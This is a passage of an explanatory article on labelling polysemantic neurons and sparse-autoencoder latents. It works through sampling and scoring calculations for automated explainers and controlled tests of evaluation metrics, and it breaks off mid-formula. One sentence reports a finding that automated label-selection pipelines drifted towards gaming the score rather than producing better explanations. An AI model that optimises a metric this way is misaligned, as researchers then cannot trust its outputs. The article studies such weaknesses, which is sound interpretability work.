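# Single natural-language labels for neurons and features with several meanings

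## Units with several meanings and how they are labelled

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another neural network respond to. Networks contain hundreds of thousands or millions of these parts, too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers collect texts or images that activate a given part, show them to a language model, and keep the short description it writes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical descriptions. But many parts respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and one short description then has to stand for all of them.

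### Neurons, latents and polysemantic units

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward network that turns one list of numbers into another through an intermediate list, and a neuron is one position in that intermediate list. The neuron takes a single value for each token, called its activation. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as active when that value is positive. Neurons in image models work in much the same way, with regions of a picture in place of tokens.

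A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a neuron that takes a large value on the word "blue" and stays near zero on everything else. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. Each of these meanings is a sense of the neuron. The dominant sense accounts for most of the neuron's sampled activations, and any other sense is secondary. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to each concept, which labelling methods that look only at inputs do not check.

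Polysemantic neurons are a nuisance well beyond labelling. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, a single connection between them carries 25 possible relations, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, pointed out. One response has been to look for better parts to study. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns the layer's list of activations, h, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation ĥ by adding up one stored direction for each non-zero entry. In the standard version, training minimises

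‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, the second grows with the total activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a latent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with autoencoders of up to 131,000 latents, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

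Latents tend to be more monosemantic than neurons, but a latent can still mix several meanings because the training objective measures only error and sparsity. Researchers label neurons and latents with the same tools because both produce one number per input. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic unit is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presented several images made by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise the neuron's activation, with an extra term that pushed the images to differ from one another. The images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

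The neuron that responds to both cats and cars appears to detect them separately, rather than a shared quality such as sleekness. AISafety.info, an educational site, explains that a neuron for sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, so images generated to excite it should contain some. According to the site, experiments of this sort produced only cats and cars. Olah and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the details of the generated images, which contain feline eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

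This is good evidence against sleekness and any other shared concept that someone can name and test, but it cannot exclude a concept that nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for, and some units that look polysemantic may represent such concepts. Whether a unit has several meanings or one unnamed meaning matters less for labelling than it might seem, because a label can only use words that people have.

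One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction, though the features then interfere somewhat. The interference does little harm as long as features that share neurons seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in InceptionV1, where one layer has a neuron devoted to cars and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons because there are fewer neurons than features, but polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Polysemanticity is an observation about what units respond to, which superposition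 is a hypothesis to explain. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. For example, if a network stores two features in two neurons along diagonal directions, at least one of the neurons will respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

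### The standard labelling procedure

The usual way of labelling units goes back to a project at OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the steps:

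1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, take the five excerpts with the highest single activations. Texts or images on which a unit is active, picked out to show what it responds to, are its activating examples.
3. Write out each excerpt as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one, and give the lists to GPT-4, the explainer. It writes a short description, the label.
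4. Give the label alone to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activations on excerpts that the explainer never saw.

The correlation between predicted and real activations is the simulation score. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. (The number of excerpts varies with the account: Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give 50,000 examples and the top 20.)

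The last step is difficult in practice because neurons are rarely active, and a handful of random excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the OpenAI team therefore added "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mixture of the most strongly activating excerpts and random ones. The team also used these scores to set polysemanticity aside in what became the field's most widely copied scoring scheme. According to Atkinson and Feucht, polysemantic neurons may have no simple explanation, and the team wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem had already been solved.

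When OpenAI released its neuron labels, just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more. The company listed among the method's limitations that a neuron's behaviour may be "impossible to describe succinctly". It gave as examples a highly polysemantic neuron and a neuron for a single concept that humans do not understand or cannot name.

Later work has kept the general procedure but changed the details. Lee and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and numbers with ordinary text, and marked the strongly active tokens with square brackets, listed them at the end, or did both. The new prompts were roughly half as long. They improved the labels when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no clear difference with GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues adapted the procedure to latents. They collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short activating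 examples per latent, with the active tokens emphasised and their strengths given after each example. One latent is active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

A label depends heavily on the examples used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the examples that activate a latent most strongly often yields a concise, specific label that misses the rest of what the latent responds to. Drawing examples evenly from ten bands of activation strength can yield a label too broad to be informative.

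They also proposed scoring methods that need less compute. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that a good label should above all separate the texts that activate it from those that do not. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and a series of whole texts and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. The score measures how often it is right. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the unit. Detection penalizes errors about location less, because the scorer need not find the right token, while fuzzing penalizes errors about context less. A label that names the right word but omits the context in which it must occur can therefore do well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection.

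*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) bases each score on 100 texts per latent, half of them non-activating and half spread across the bands of activation strength. Labelling 540 latents cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring, so researchers have an incentive to test each label on few texts. More recent systems use an agent to run the process. The one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has tools for generating, refining and ranking hypotheses about a latent.

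Users usually end up seeing a single line. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, one latent of GPT-2 Small is labelled "phrases related to simulator programs", written by GPT-3.5, and beneath it "references to simulators and simulator-related terms", written by GPT-4o mini. Both labels describe the same sense, so the number of labels a unit has does not show how many meanings it has.

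### What a single label can do with a mixed unit

A hypothetical latent activates on bread-making, chess notation and Portuguese place names. The explainer might receive 20 activating examples, of which 14 concern bread, five chess and one Portugal.

A single label may name only the dominant sense, such as "bread-making and dough". This label is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers that the unit also responds to chess. Its coverage, the share of the unit's activations that at least one label accounts for, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues argue that the standard methods assume one concept per unit and so create an "illusion of monosemanticity".

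The explainer may instead list the senses in a disjunctive label, such as "bread-making, chess notation or Portuguese place names". This label covers every sense here, but it doesn't show that bread-making is 14 times as common as Portuguese place names. An explainer given only one Portuguese example among 20 could also reasonably treat it as noise and omit that sense, and the label would then look complete when it wasn't.

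The remaining option is a general label, such as "specialised terms in informative writing". All 20 examples fit that description, but so do countless texts that don't activate the latent. A score based only on coverage would rank this label as high as the disjunctive one, so a useful score must also count false alarms. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes the "vague generalizations" of existing methods to their use of a single description. That is probably part of the cause, but explainers also write vague labels for other units. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write overly broad or generic summaries, and the OpenAI project credits Leo Gao with first noticing the problem there. A vague label is therefore only weak evidence that a unit is mixed.

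### Senses, facets and variants

All of this assumes that one can count a unit's senses, which is difficult even for the cat and car neuron. *Feature Visualization* lists cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues list cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, while AISafety.info lists only cats and cars. Nobody disputes what the neuron responds to, but it has two, three or four senses depending on how one groups the images.

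Cat faces and cat legs are better described as facets, different appearances of one idea. *Feature Visualization* gives a clearer example, a neuron that responds to many kinds of ball. A golf ball and a football look quite different, but both are balls. Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to either. In their glossary, they call any unit that responds to several different cases multifaceted, and use "polysemantic" only for those whose cases are unrelated. The sleekness test is one way to tell related cases from unrelated ones. If "ball" is the right description, the neuron should also respond to some kind of ball that was not among the examples. The label "sleek" failed this test because the neuron it was meant to describe did not respond to ferrets.

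Different tokens can be variants of one meaning, such as "colour", "color" and "Colours", though a program that compares tokens may well separate them. Conversely, one word can have several meanings. Barez and colleagues use the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A unit active on both has two senses if we count by meaning, yet the label "the word 'bank'" would describe it completely.

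Relatedness comes in degrees, so no definition will settle every case. For a unit active on judges, prisons and police officers, one researcher might record a single sense, law enforcement, and consider one label adequate. Another might record three senses from the same activations and conclude that a single label hides two of them. A method that divides examples finely will therefore classify almost every unit as polysemantic. Its extra labels may look like recovered meanings, even though some are only facets or spellings of a meaning that the old label already covered.

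## What calculation predicts: how a second meaning is lost

The standard procedure can lose one of a unit's two senses even when nobody disputes that the unit has both. The examples may not include that sense, the explainer may leave it out, and the label may still score well. To show how easily this happens, the calculation uses a hypothetical latent that is active only on bread-making and chess notation, with bread-making the dominant sense. Its numbers follow from stated assumptions, not from any experiment or published paper.

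### Picking the examples

Let p be the share of chess among the texts that activate the latent. A randomly drawn text is about bread with probability 1 − p, so n random texts contain no chess with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose bread is 50 times as common as chess, as in one GPT-2 neuron, so that p = 1/51. Five random examples then include no chess 91% of the time, 20 examples include none 67% of the time, and 40 examples, the number Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer, include none 45% of the time. If the second sense is more common, with p = 0.1, 20 examples miss it only 12% of the time.

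The explainer may treat a single chess text as noise, and at p = 1/51, a sample of 40 includes two or more chess texts only 18% of the time. A bigger sample would help. About 3/p examples give a 95% chance of including the sense at least once, or roughly 150 examples here and 30 when p = 0.1.

Drawing the 40 examples evenly from ten bands of activation strength does little to reduce the probability of missing chess. If each band holds a tenth of the activations and chess is spread evenly over them, the probability stays at 45%. If every chess text falls in the same band, chess makes up 10/51 of that band, and the four examples drawn from it all miss chess with probability (41/51)⁴, or 42%.

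Taking only the strongest examples is worse, because a sense can then be missed no matter how common it is. Suppose bread texts produce activations between 6 and 10 and chess texts produce activations between 1 and 4. The top 20 examples will all be about bread as long as at least 20 bread texts exist, even if chess accounts for 99% of the activations. A sense can also be missed when the ranges overlap. Suppose the two senses are equally common, but 1 in 100 bread texts passes the cut-off for the strongest examples and only 1 in 10,000 chess texts does. Bread texts then outnumber chess texts 100 to 1 above the cut-off, and a random sample of 20 examples from above it would contain no chess 82% of the time.

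Real latents do look different at the top. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, report that the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier than the strongest ones. Paulo and colleagues give a clear example from Gemma 2 9B. The strongest examples for one latent nearly all contain the word "buffer", and the explainer duly described the concept of a buffer. A random sample also contained Civil War buffs, buffets, the goalkeeper Buffon and Buffy the vampire slayer. A label written from examples across the whole range mentioned both buffers and Buffy, and its detection score was 0.93, against 0.74 for the narrow label. (One could argue that this latent has a single sense, the letters "buff", but neither label put it that way.)

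Wider sampling can also lower a label's score. For a latent that responds to food, the explainer used the strongest examples to write a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. With random examples, it wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and the score fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. On average, the wider sample still seems better. In a 2024 blog post on an earlier version of this work, the research group EleutherAI found that labels for GPT-2 latents scored higher when the examples came from the whole distribution. The group noted that this was to be expected, because the test texts came from the whole distribution too.

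Kopf and colleagues collected 1,000 excerpts per unit, spaced across the top 1% of its activation values. With that many excerpts, a sense that accounts for 1 in 51 of the activations in that range is almost certain to appear, but a sense that activates the unit too weakly to reach the top 1% will not.

### Condensing the examples into one description

Suppose the sample does include chess, with two texts about it and 18 about bread. The explainer's output then depends partly on its instructions, and many published prompts leave little room for a second meaning.

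The prompt that Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 appears in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024). It describes each neuron as looking for "some particular thing", requires a summary "in a single sentence", and ends with "the main thing the neuron does is to find" for GPT-4 to complete. The main thing in these 20 texts is bread, so an explainer that follows the instructions will leave out chess. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps nearly the same instructions for models that process both images and text, with only the top five samples for each neuron. The prompt in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, similarly calls for "the main pattern" in the ten strongest examples. It also includes 15 tokens on which the unit is inactive, which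 may discourage vague labels but can't restore a missing sense.

Telling the explainer to account for every activation causes a different problem. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which studies latents in models built from many specialised sub-networks, tells the explainer to "isolate the single common thread that explains every activation", preferably in two to six words. The explainer must now account for the two chess texts, but bread and chess share no theme specific to them. It has to either break the rule or use a broad label such as "step-by-step procedures", which also fits knitting patterns and tax forms.

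A label such as "bread or chess" would keep both meanings, but Paulo and colleagues told their explainer, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." They also told it that it didn't have to mention uninformative examples, and two chess texts among 18 about bread could easily look uninformative.

A limit on label length is mainly a problem when a unit has many senses or when the label shrinks to a single word. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 10 to 20 tokens as the typical length of a label, which is enough for two meanings, as in "bread-making or chess notation". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* explainer setting, which according to its description "forces concise explanations", has produced single-word labels such as "office", "many" and "Bro".

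A short label can also come with a warning that the unit may have several meanings. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), which studies small add-ons used to fine-tune a model, had GPT-5 mini describe each unit and then grade it as clear, broad or noisy, or apparently polysemantic. The prompt also describes some activations as noise and directs the explainer to what the examples have in common, so the description may still omit chess, but a reader who sees the polysemantic grade at least knows to look further. The first prompt in *NeuronScope* calls only for the features that make the neuron activate, and a second model then splits the answer into separate conditions.

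Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* setting sometimes publishes an explainer's reasoning by mistake in place of its label, which shows how some explainers handled mixed examples. The reasoning refers to a limit of 3 to 20 words and a rule against listing tokens. For one latent, the token list was mostly pronouns. The reasoning describes two other tokens as ones that "feel like outliers or noise" and ends with "societal beliefs and judgments". For another, it picks out a pair of phrases that "seems dominant" in the examples, and the label on Neuronpedia begins "identifying words". A third latent's texts covered burn infections, a zip archive, Paralympic shooting and a North Korean diplomat. The reasoning concludes that the pattern must be "more structural" and turns to the beginnings of phrases and names. In a fourth case, the reasoning alternates between "introducing explanations or questions"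 and the most prominent phrase, "what does".

These cases show how each kind of label forms, but not how often. The reasoning leaked because the model failed to follow the format, so difficult units are probably over-represented, and some of them may not respond to anything coherent. Looking for what the texts have in common is also sometimes right. Given Welsh, Irish, Breton and Manx texts, an explainer on Neuronpedia considered listing the languages but correctly chose the umbrella term "Celtic languages".

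Explainers also don't always follow instructions. Paulo and colleagues had set a rule against lists, but the label that mentioned both buffers and Buffy was still disjunctive.

### Scoring a label that names one sense

Suppose the final label is "bread-making and dough". Let q be the share of the latent's activations that this label misses. If the test texts have the same mix as the pool, q equals p. Assume that no text contains both bread and chess, that the latent is either on or off and is on for every bread text, and that the scorer applies the label perfectly.

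Recall is the share of activating texts that the scorer marks as activating. Here it is 1 − q, the same as the label's coverage. Precision is the share of marked texts that really do activate the latent, and it is 1, because the scorer marks only bread texts. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is therefore

F1 = 2(1 − q) / (2 − q)

Balanced detection accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating texts (1 − q) and on non-activating texts (1), which is 1 − q/2.

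The correlation takes another step. Let a be the share of all texts on which the latent is on. The predictions are on for a share a(1 − q), and whenever they are on, so is the latent. The covariance is then a(1 − q)(1 − a), and the variances are a(1 − a) for the latent and a(1 − q)[1 − a(1 − q)] for the predictions. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

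correlation = √[(1 − q)(1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − q))]

For a rarely active unit, a is close to zero, so the correlation is about √(1 − q). The same formula holds if one counts tokens instead of texts.

| Share of activations missed (q) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, rare unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
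| 1/51 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A label's score is rightly mediocre when it omits half of what the unit does, but excellent when it omits a tenth. On these assumptions, a label can reach a correlation of 0.8 while missing 36% of the activations. Just over 1,000 of OpenAI's neuron labels reached that correlation.

The test may also contain no chess, in which case the bread label gets a perfect score. At p = 1/51, this happens 37% of the time with 50 activating texts, the number EleutherAI used, and 14% with the 100 that Paulo and colleagues used. If the test texts come only from the strongest activations, a weak sense can be missing from both the examples and the test, and then the omission won't affect the score. Paulo and colleagues make the same criticism of evaluations in which labels are written from top examples and then tested on a small part of the distribution.

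### Choosing the best of several labels

If several candidate labels all come from the same 20 examples, keeping the highest-scoring one can't recover chess in the 67% of cases where those examples contain none. Drawing fresh examples for each candidate is better, because five sets of 20 amount to 100 draws, which include chess 86% of the time. An explainer given a chess example still has to mention chess in its label.

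Even then, the score may not identify the better label. Suppose one candidate of five names both senses and the other four name only bread. The scorer judges each text correctly 85% of the time, and each candidate is tested on its own random sample of 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The fuller label has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.850, against 0.843 for the others, but chance alone moves each score by about 0.025. The fuller label therefore scores highest only about 27% of the time, compared with 20% if the label were picked at random, so selection hardly works for a second sense this rare. If chess made up a tenth of the activations, the figure would be about 62%, so selection works tolerably when the second sense is more common.

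Testing every candidate on the same texts would remove some of the noise, but with only one or two chess texts in the test, a slightly better description of bread could still score highest. *NeuronScope* criticises best-of-several selection for lacking a feedback loop. A loop that used a single score for the whole unit would have the same problem, but *NeuronScope* scores each sense separately, which avoids this. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the standard pipeline and their own agent. They concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the score instead of producing better explanations.

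### Scoring a vague label

The general label "specialised terms in informative writing" has a recall of 1, but it also fits some share f of the texts on which the latent is inactive, so its balanced accuracy is 1 − f/2. The bread label's score has the same form, with the share of missed activations in place of f, so the label with the smaller error share scores higher. If chess accounts for 1 in 51 activations, the general label scores lower than the bread label when it fits more than 2% of inactive texts. If the senses are evenly split, it scores lower only when it fits more than half of them. A pipeline that selects labels by this score will therefore tend to drop rare senses and cover common ones with a vague label, unless it also includes disjunctive labels among the candidates.

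The test's even mix of active and inactive texts makes vague labels look much better than they are. Suppose the vague label fits 10% of inactive texts. With equal numbers of each kind, its precision is 0.91, its balanced accuracy 0.95 and its correlation 0.90. But Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data. If this latent is active on 0.1% of texts, the label fits about 100 inactive texts for every active one. Its precision in ordinary text falls to 0.01 and its correlation to 0.09, while its recall and balanced accuracy stay the same.

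The choice of inactive texts also affects which labeling errors a test reveals. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random inactive texts seldom contain "stop", so a test that uses them finds few false alarms. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and it loses recall in any test that includes "won't stop". Testing with random inactive texts therefore reveals the narrow label's error more readily than the broad one's. For a label as broad as "informative writing", the false alarms are easier to find than a narrow label's misses, because the label fits many random texts.

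### When the assumptions fail

A text can contain both senses. If half the chess texts also mention bread, a scorer that judges whole texts will correctly mark that half as activating, but only because they mention bread. The share that the bread label appears to miss then falls from q to q/2.

Activations also vary in strength, which affects the correlation most. If chess activates the latent at s times the strength of bread, the correlation for a rare unit becomes √[(1 − q) / (1 − q + qs²)]. When chess accounts for half the activations but is only 0.3 times as strong, the bread label's correlation is 0.96, compared with 0.71 at equal strengths. A weak sense is therefore easy to miss among the strongest examples, and omitting it from the label lowers the correlation only slightly. Omitting a strong sense lowers it much more. With q = 0.1 and chess three times as strong as bread, the correlation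 is 0.71, compared with 0.95 at equal strengths. Detection accuracy stays the same in both cases because it depends only on whether the latent is on.

The latent may also fail to activate on many texts about bread. Precision then drops below 1 and the label scores worse for a reason unrelated to chess, so we can't tell from a low score which fault a label has.

The assumption of a perfect scorer is the hardest to defend. If the scorer is right 85% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, the gap between the full label and the bread label shrinks to 70% of its ideal size. The scorer's instructions can also change the result. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by gradual refinement, includes the line "Try not to be overly specific in your interpretation of the explanation" in its scoring prompt. A lenient scorer can give a narrow label credit for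 texts the label doesn't describe, but it may also produce more false alarms.

An imperfect scorer can reverse the ranking. For one latent, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an automatic label, "The phrase 'so far'", with a human one that also covered "thus far" and "to date". The automatic label scored 97.5% on detection and the human one 59%. These phrases are variants of one meaning, not separate senses, but by the formulas above, adding them should leave the score unchanged or improve it. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra qualifications confused the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, naming a second sense may also lower a label's score, at least when the wording is as complicated as the human label's, which says the latent "activates on 'so' or 'thus' as part of" a longer phrase.

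## Controlled tests on units whose meanings are known

Nobody has a complete list of what a unit in a trained network responds to, so it is hard to prove that its label leaves something out. Some researchers avoid this problem by taking a unit with a correct label, damaging the label, and checking whether its score falls. Others build an artificial unit that responds to two chosen concepts and compare the explainer's description with those two concepts.

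### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, damaged correct labels to test 18 scoring metrics, many from earlier studies. They introduce the problem with a hypothetical unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". They compare four labels on recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

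| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, so of these three measures only IoU identifies "pet" as the right label. F1 would too, because it equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU) and therefore always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The label "dog" has perfect precision even though, like the bread label earlier, it names only the most common thing the unit responds to.

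A unit that responds to dogs and cats can be labeled "pet" because English has a word that covers both. If the unit responded to dogs and trains instead, the right label would be "dog or train", but the label "dog" would get the same scores in both cases. These metrics only compare sets of inputs, so they can't distinguish unrelated senses from varieties of one thing.

### Deleting and adding labels

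Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests. Both start with a unit, the concept that best describes it, and a list that marks each input 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. In the missing labels test, they change each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, as if the label covered only half of what it should. In the extra labels test, they change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, as if the label were too general.

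Either change makes the label worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score. They rescale the metrics to run from 0 to 1 and count the units for which the score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this happens for more than 90% of units in both tests, both on real units and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The real units came from eight settings and included neurons from image classifiers and language models.

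Inverse AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it.

| Metric | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
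| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Precision fails the missing labels test because deleting labels at random leaves the remaining ones just as accurate. With MAD, the inputs that lose their labels join the comparison group, which is usually so large that they hardly change its average. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on one text in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. A perfect label has a MAD of 1. If half the labels are deleted, the labelled texts still average 1 and the average of the unlabelled ones rises from 0 to about 0.0005, so MAD falls by about 0.0005. Inverse AUC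 falls by about 0.00025. On real units, whose activations vary in strength, deleting labels at random can also raise these scores by chance, which probably explains why the percentages are so close to 50.

Oikarinen and colleagues imitated OpenAI's top-and-random sampling with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. In the extra labels test, correlation then fell for only 60.3% of units, compared with 99.9% without this sampling, because a small random sample seldom contains any of the false labels. If the concept occurs in 1% of inputs, doubling its labels puts a false one on about 1% of the remaining inputs, and 25 random inputs include at least one of those only 22% of the time. In the simulations, the score fell in 22.6% of trials at this frequency, and in 2.7% when the concept occurred in 0.1% of inputs. This sampling may also explain why Huang and colleagues found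 in 2023 that OpenAI labels with very high simulation scores could have rather low F1 scores.

Balanced accuracy, which resembles the detection score, also barely drops when a label wrongly matches a small share of inactive texts. For a unit active on one text in 1,000, marking twice as many texts as matches lowers the score by only 0.0005. A label as broad as "informative writing" would still score noticeably lower, so the metric is worse at penalizing labels that are somewhat too general than hopelessly vague ones.

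In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a candidate concept with a unit whose concept was known. Most of the units were neurons in the final layers of classifiers. They measured how reliably the correct pairings ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 at 0.81, MAD at 0.70, recall at 0.67, and correlation with top-and-random sampling at 0.66. This is good evidence that correlation can identify correct labels, but it doesn't show how well correlation detects labels that are only partly correct, since most of the units had a single class as their concept.

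### Polysemantic units as an OR of concepts

The missing labels test bears on polysemantic units through a simple model, in which the unit is active whenever at least one of its concepts is present:

unit active = A or B

A label that names only one of a unit's meanings fits only some of the inputs that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues class such a label as too specific, like the label "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Leaving a meaning out of the unit's label amounts to deleting the labels of every input that has only that meaning.

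The test deletes labels at random, but a missing sense removes a whole group of them. This difference doesn't affect metrics that only count inputs, such as recall and F1. As before, correlation falls less when the missing sense is weak.

To test whether random deletion is realistic, Oikarinen and colleagues created 400 units for broad categories in the final layer of an image classifier. They replaced each correct concept with its largest subclass, which resembles a label that names only the dominant sense. Correlation fell for all 400 units. F1 fell for 91.8%, compared with 97.4% under random deletion. MAD fell for 51.6% and inverse AUC for 54.5%. The choice of metric therefore matters in the same way when the missing inputs form a coherent group. But the subclasses of one category are related and may well activate a unit about equally, which is not guaranteed for unrelated meanings such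 as bread and chess.

A more serious limit is that the test removes half the labels, while a real secondary sense may account for only 2% of a unit's activations. The smallest deletion Oikarinen and colleagues tried was a quarter of the labels, on the final layer of one image classifier. Correlation still fell for 99.8% of units and F1 for 92.8%, but recall fell for only 75.3%, compared with 95.9% when they removed half. Recall is measured only on the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, so a smaller deletion is presumably more likely to miss all of them.

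For an ideal unit, removing 2% of the labels lowers F1 to 0.99, by the earlier formula for a label that names only the dominant sense. That fall of 0.01 is ten times the test's threshold, and F1 would pass even if the missing sense made up only 0.3% of activations. A pass therefore shows only that the score moves in the right direction, and the change may be too small to notice. The tests also rely on true records of which inputs contain a concept. In ordinary use a language model makes that judgement, and its mistakes can easily change a score by more than 0.01. Oikarinen and colleagues call passing a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable metric.

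### Scores based on generated texts

In some evaluations, a language model writes texts to fit a label. Given "bread-making", it writes texts about bread, and the evaluation compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on a stock of ordinary texts. Only the generated texts are annotated as containing the concept, although some of the ordinary ones will mention bread too. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, annotations are therefore missing from the start. People who evaluate labels this way tend to use inverse AUC or MAD, which hardly change when annotations are missing. That is sensible with such incomplete data, but it also means that the score hardly changes when a label omits a sense.

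MAD can even score an incomplete label higher than a complete one. Suppose the latent for bread-making and chess activates at 10 on bread, 4 on chess and close to 0 on nearly everything else. Texts generated from the label "bread-making" have an average activation of 10. Half the texts generated from "bread-making or chess notation" are about each subject, so their average is 7 and the complete label scores lower. The two labels score the same if both senses activate the latent equally, and the complete label scores higher only if the omitted sense activates it more strongly. Inverse AUC gives both labels almost the same score in every case, because bread and chess both activate the latent more than nearly all ordinary texts do. Kopf and colleagues used AUC and MAD to score PRISM, their method for giving a unit several labels.

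Generated texts are still useful for measuring precision. Huang and colleagues measured precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combined the two into an F1 score. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest having a model judge every text, generated or not, against the label, which would fill in the missing labels.

### Artificial text units

Tests of metrics take the label as given, so they can't show what an explainer would write about a mixed unit. The OpenAI team tried its explainer on 19 artificial puzzles. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger benchmark that includes 200 artificial text units. Of these, 140 respond to one concept, such as plants and botany, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, such as time and duration or winter sports.

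Behind every unit is Vicuna-13B, a language model with instructions to answer 1 if a word relates to the chosen concept, or to either of two chosen concepts, and 0 otherwise. The unit's activation is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

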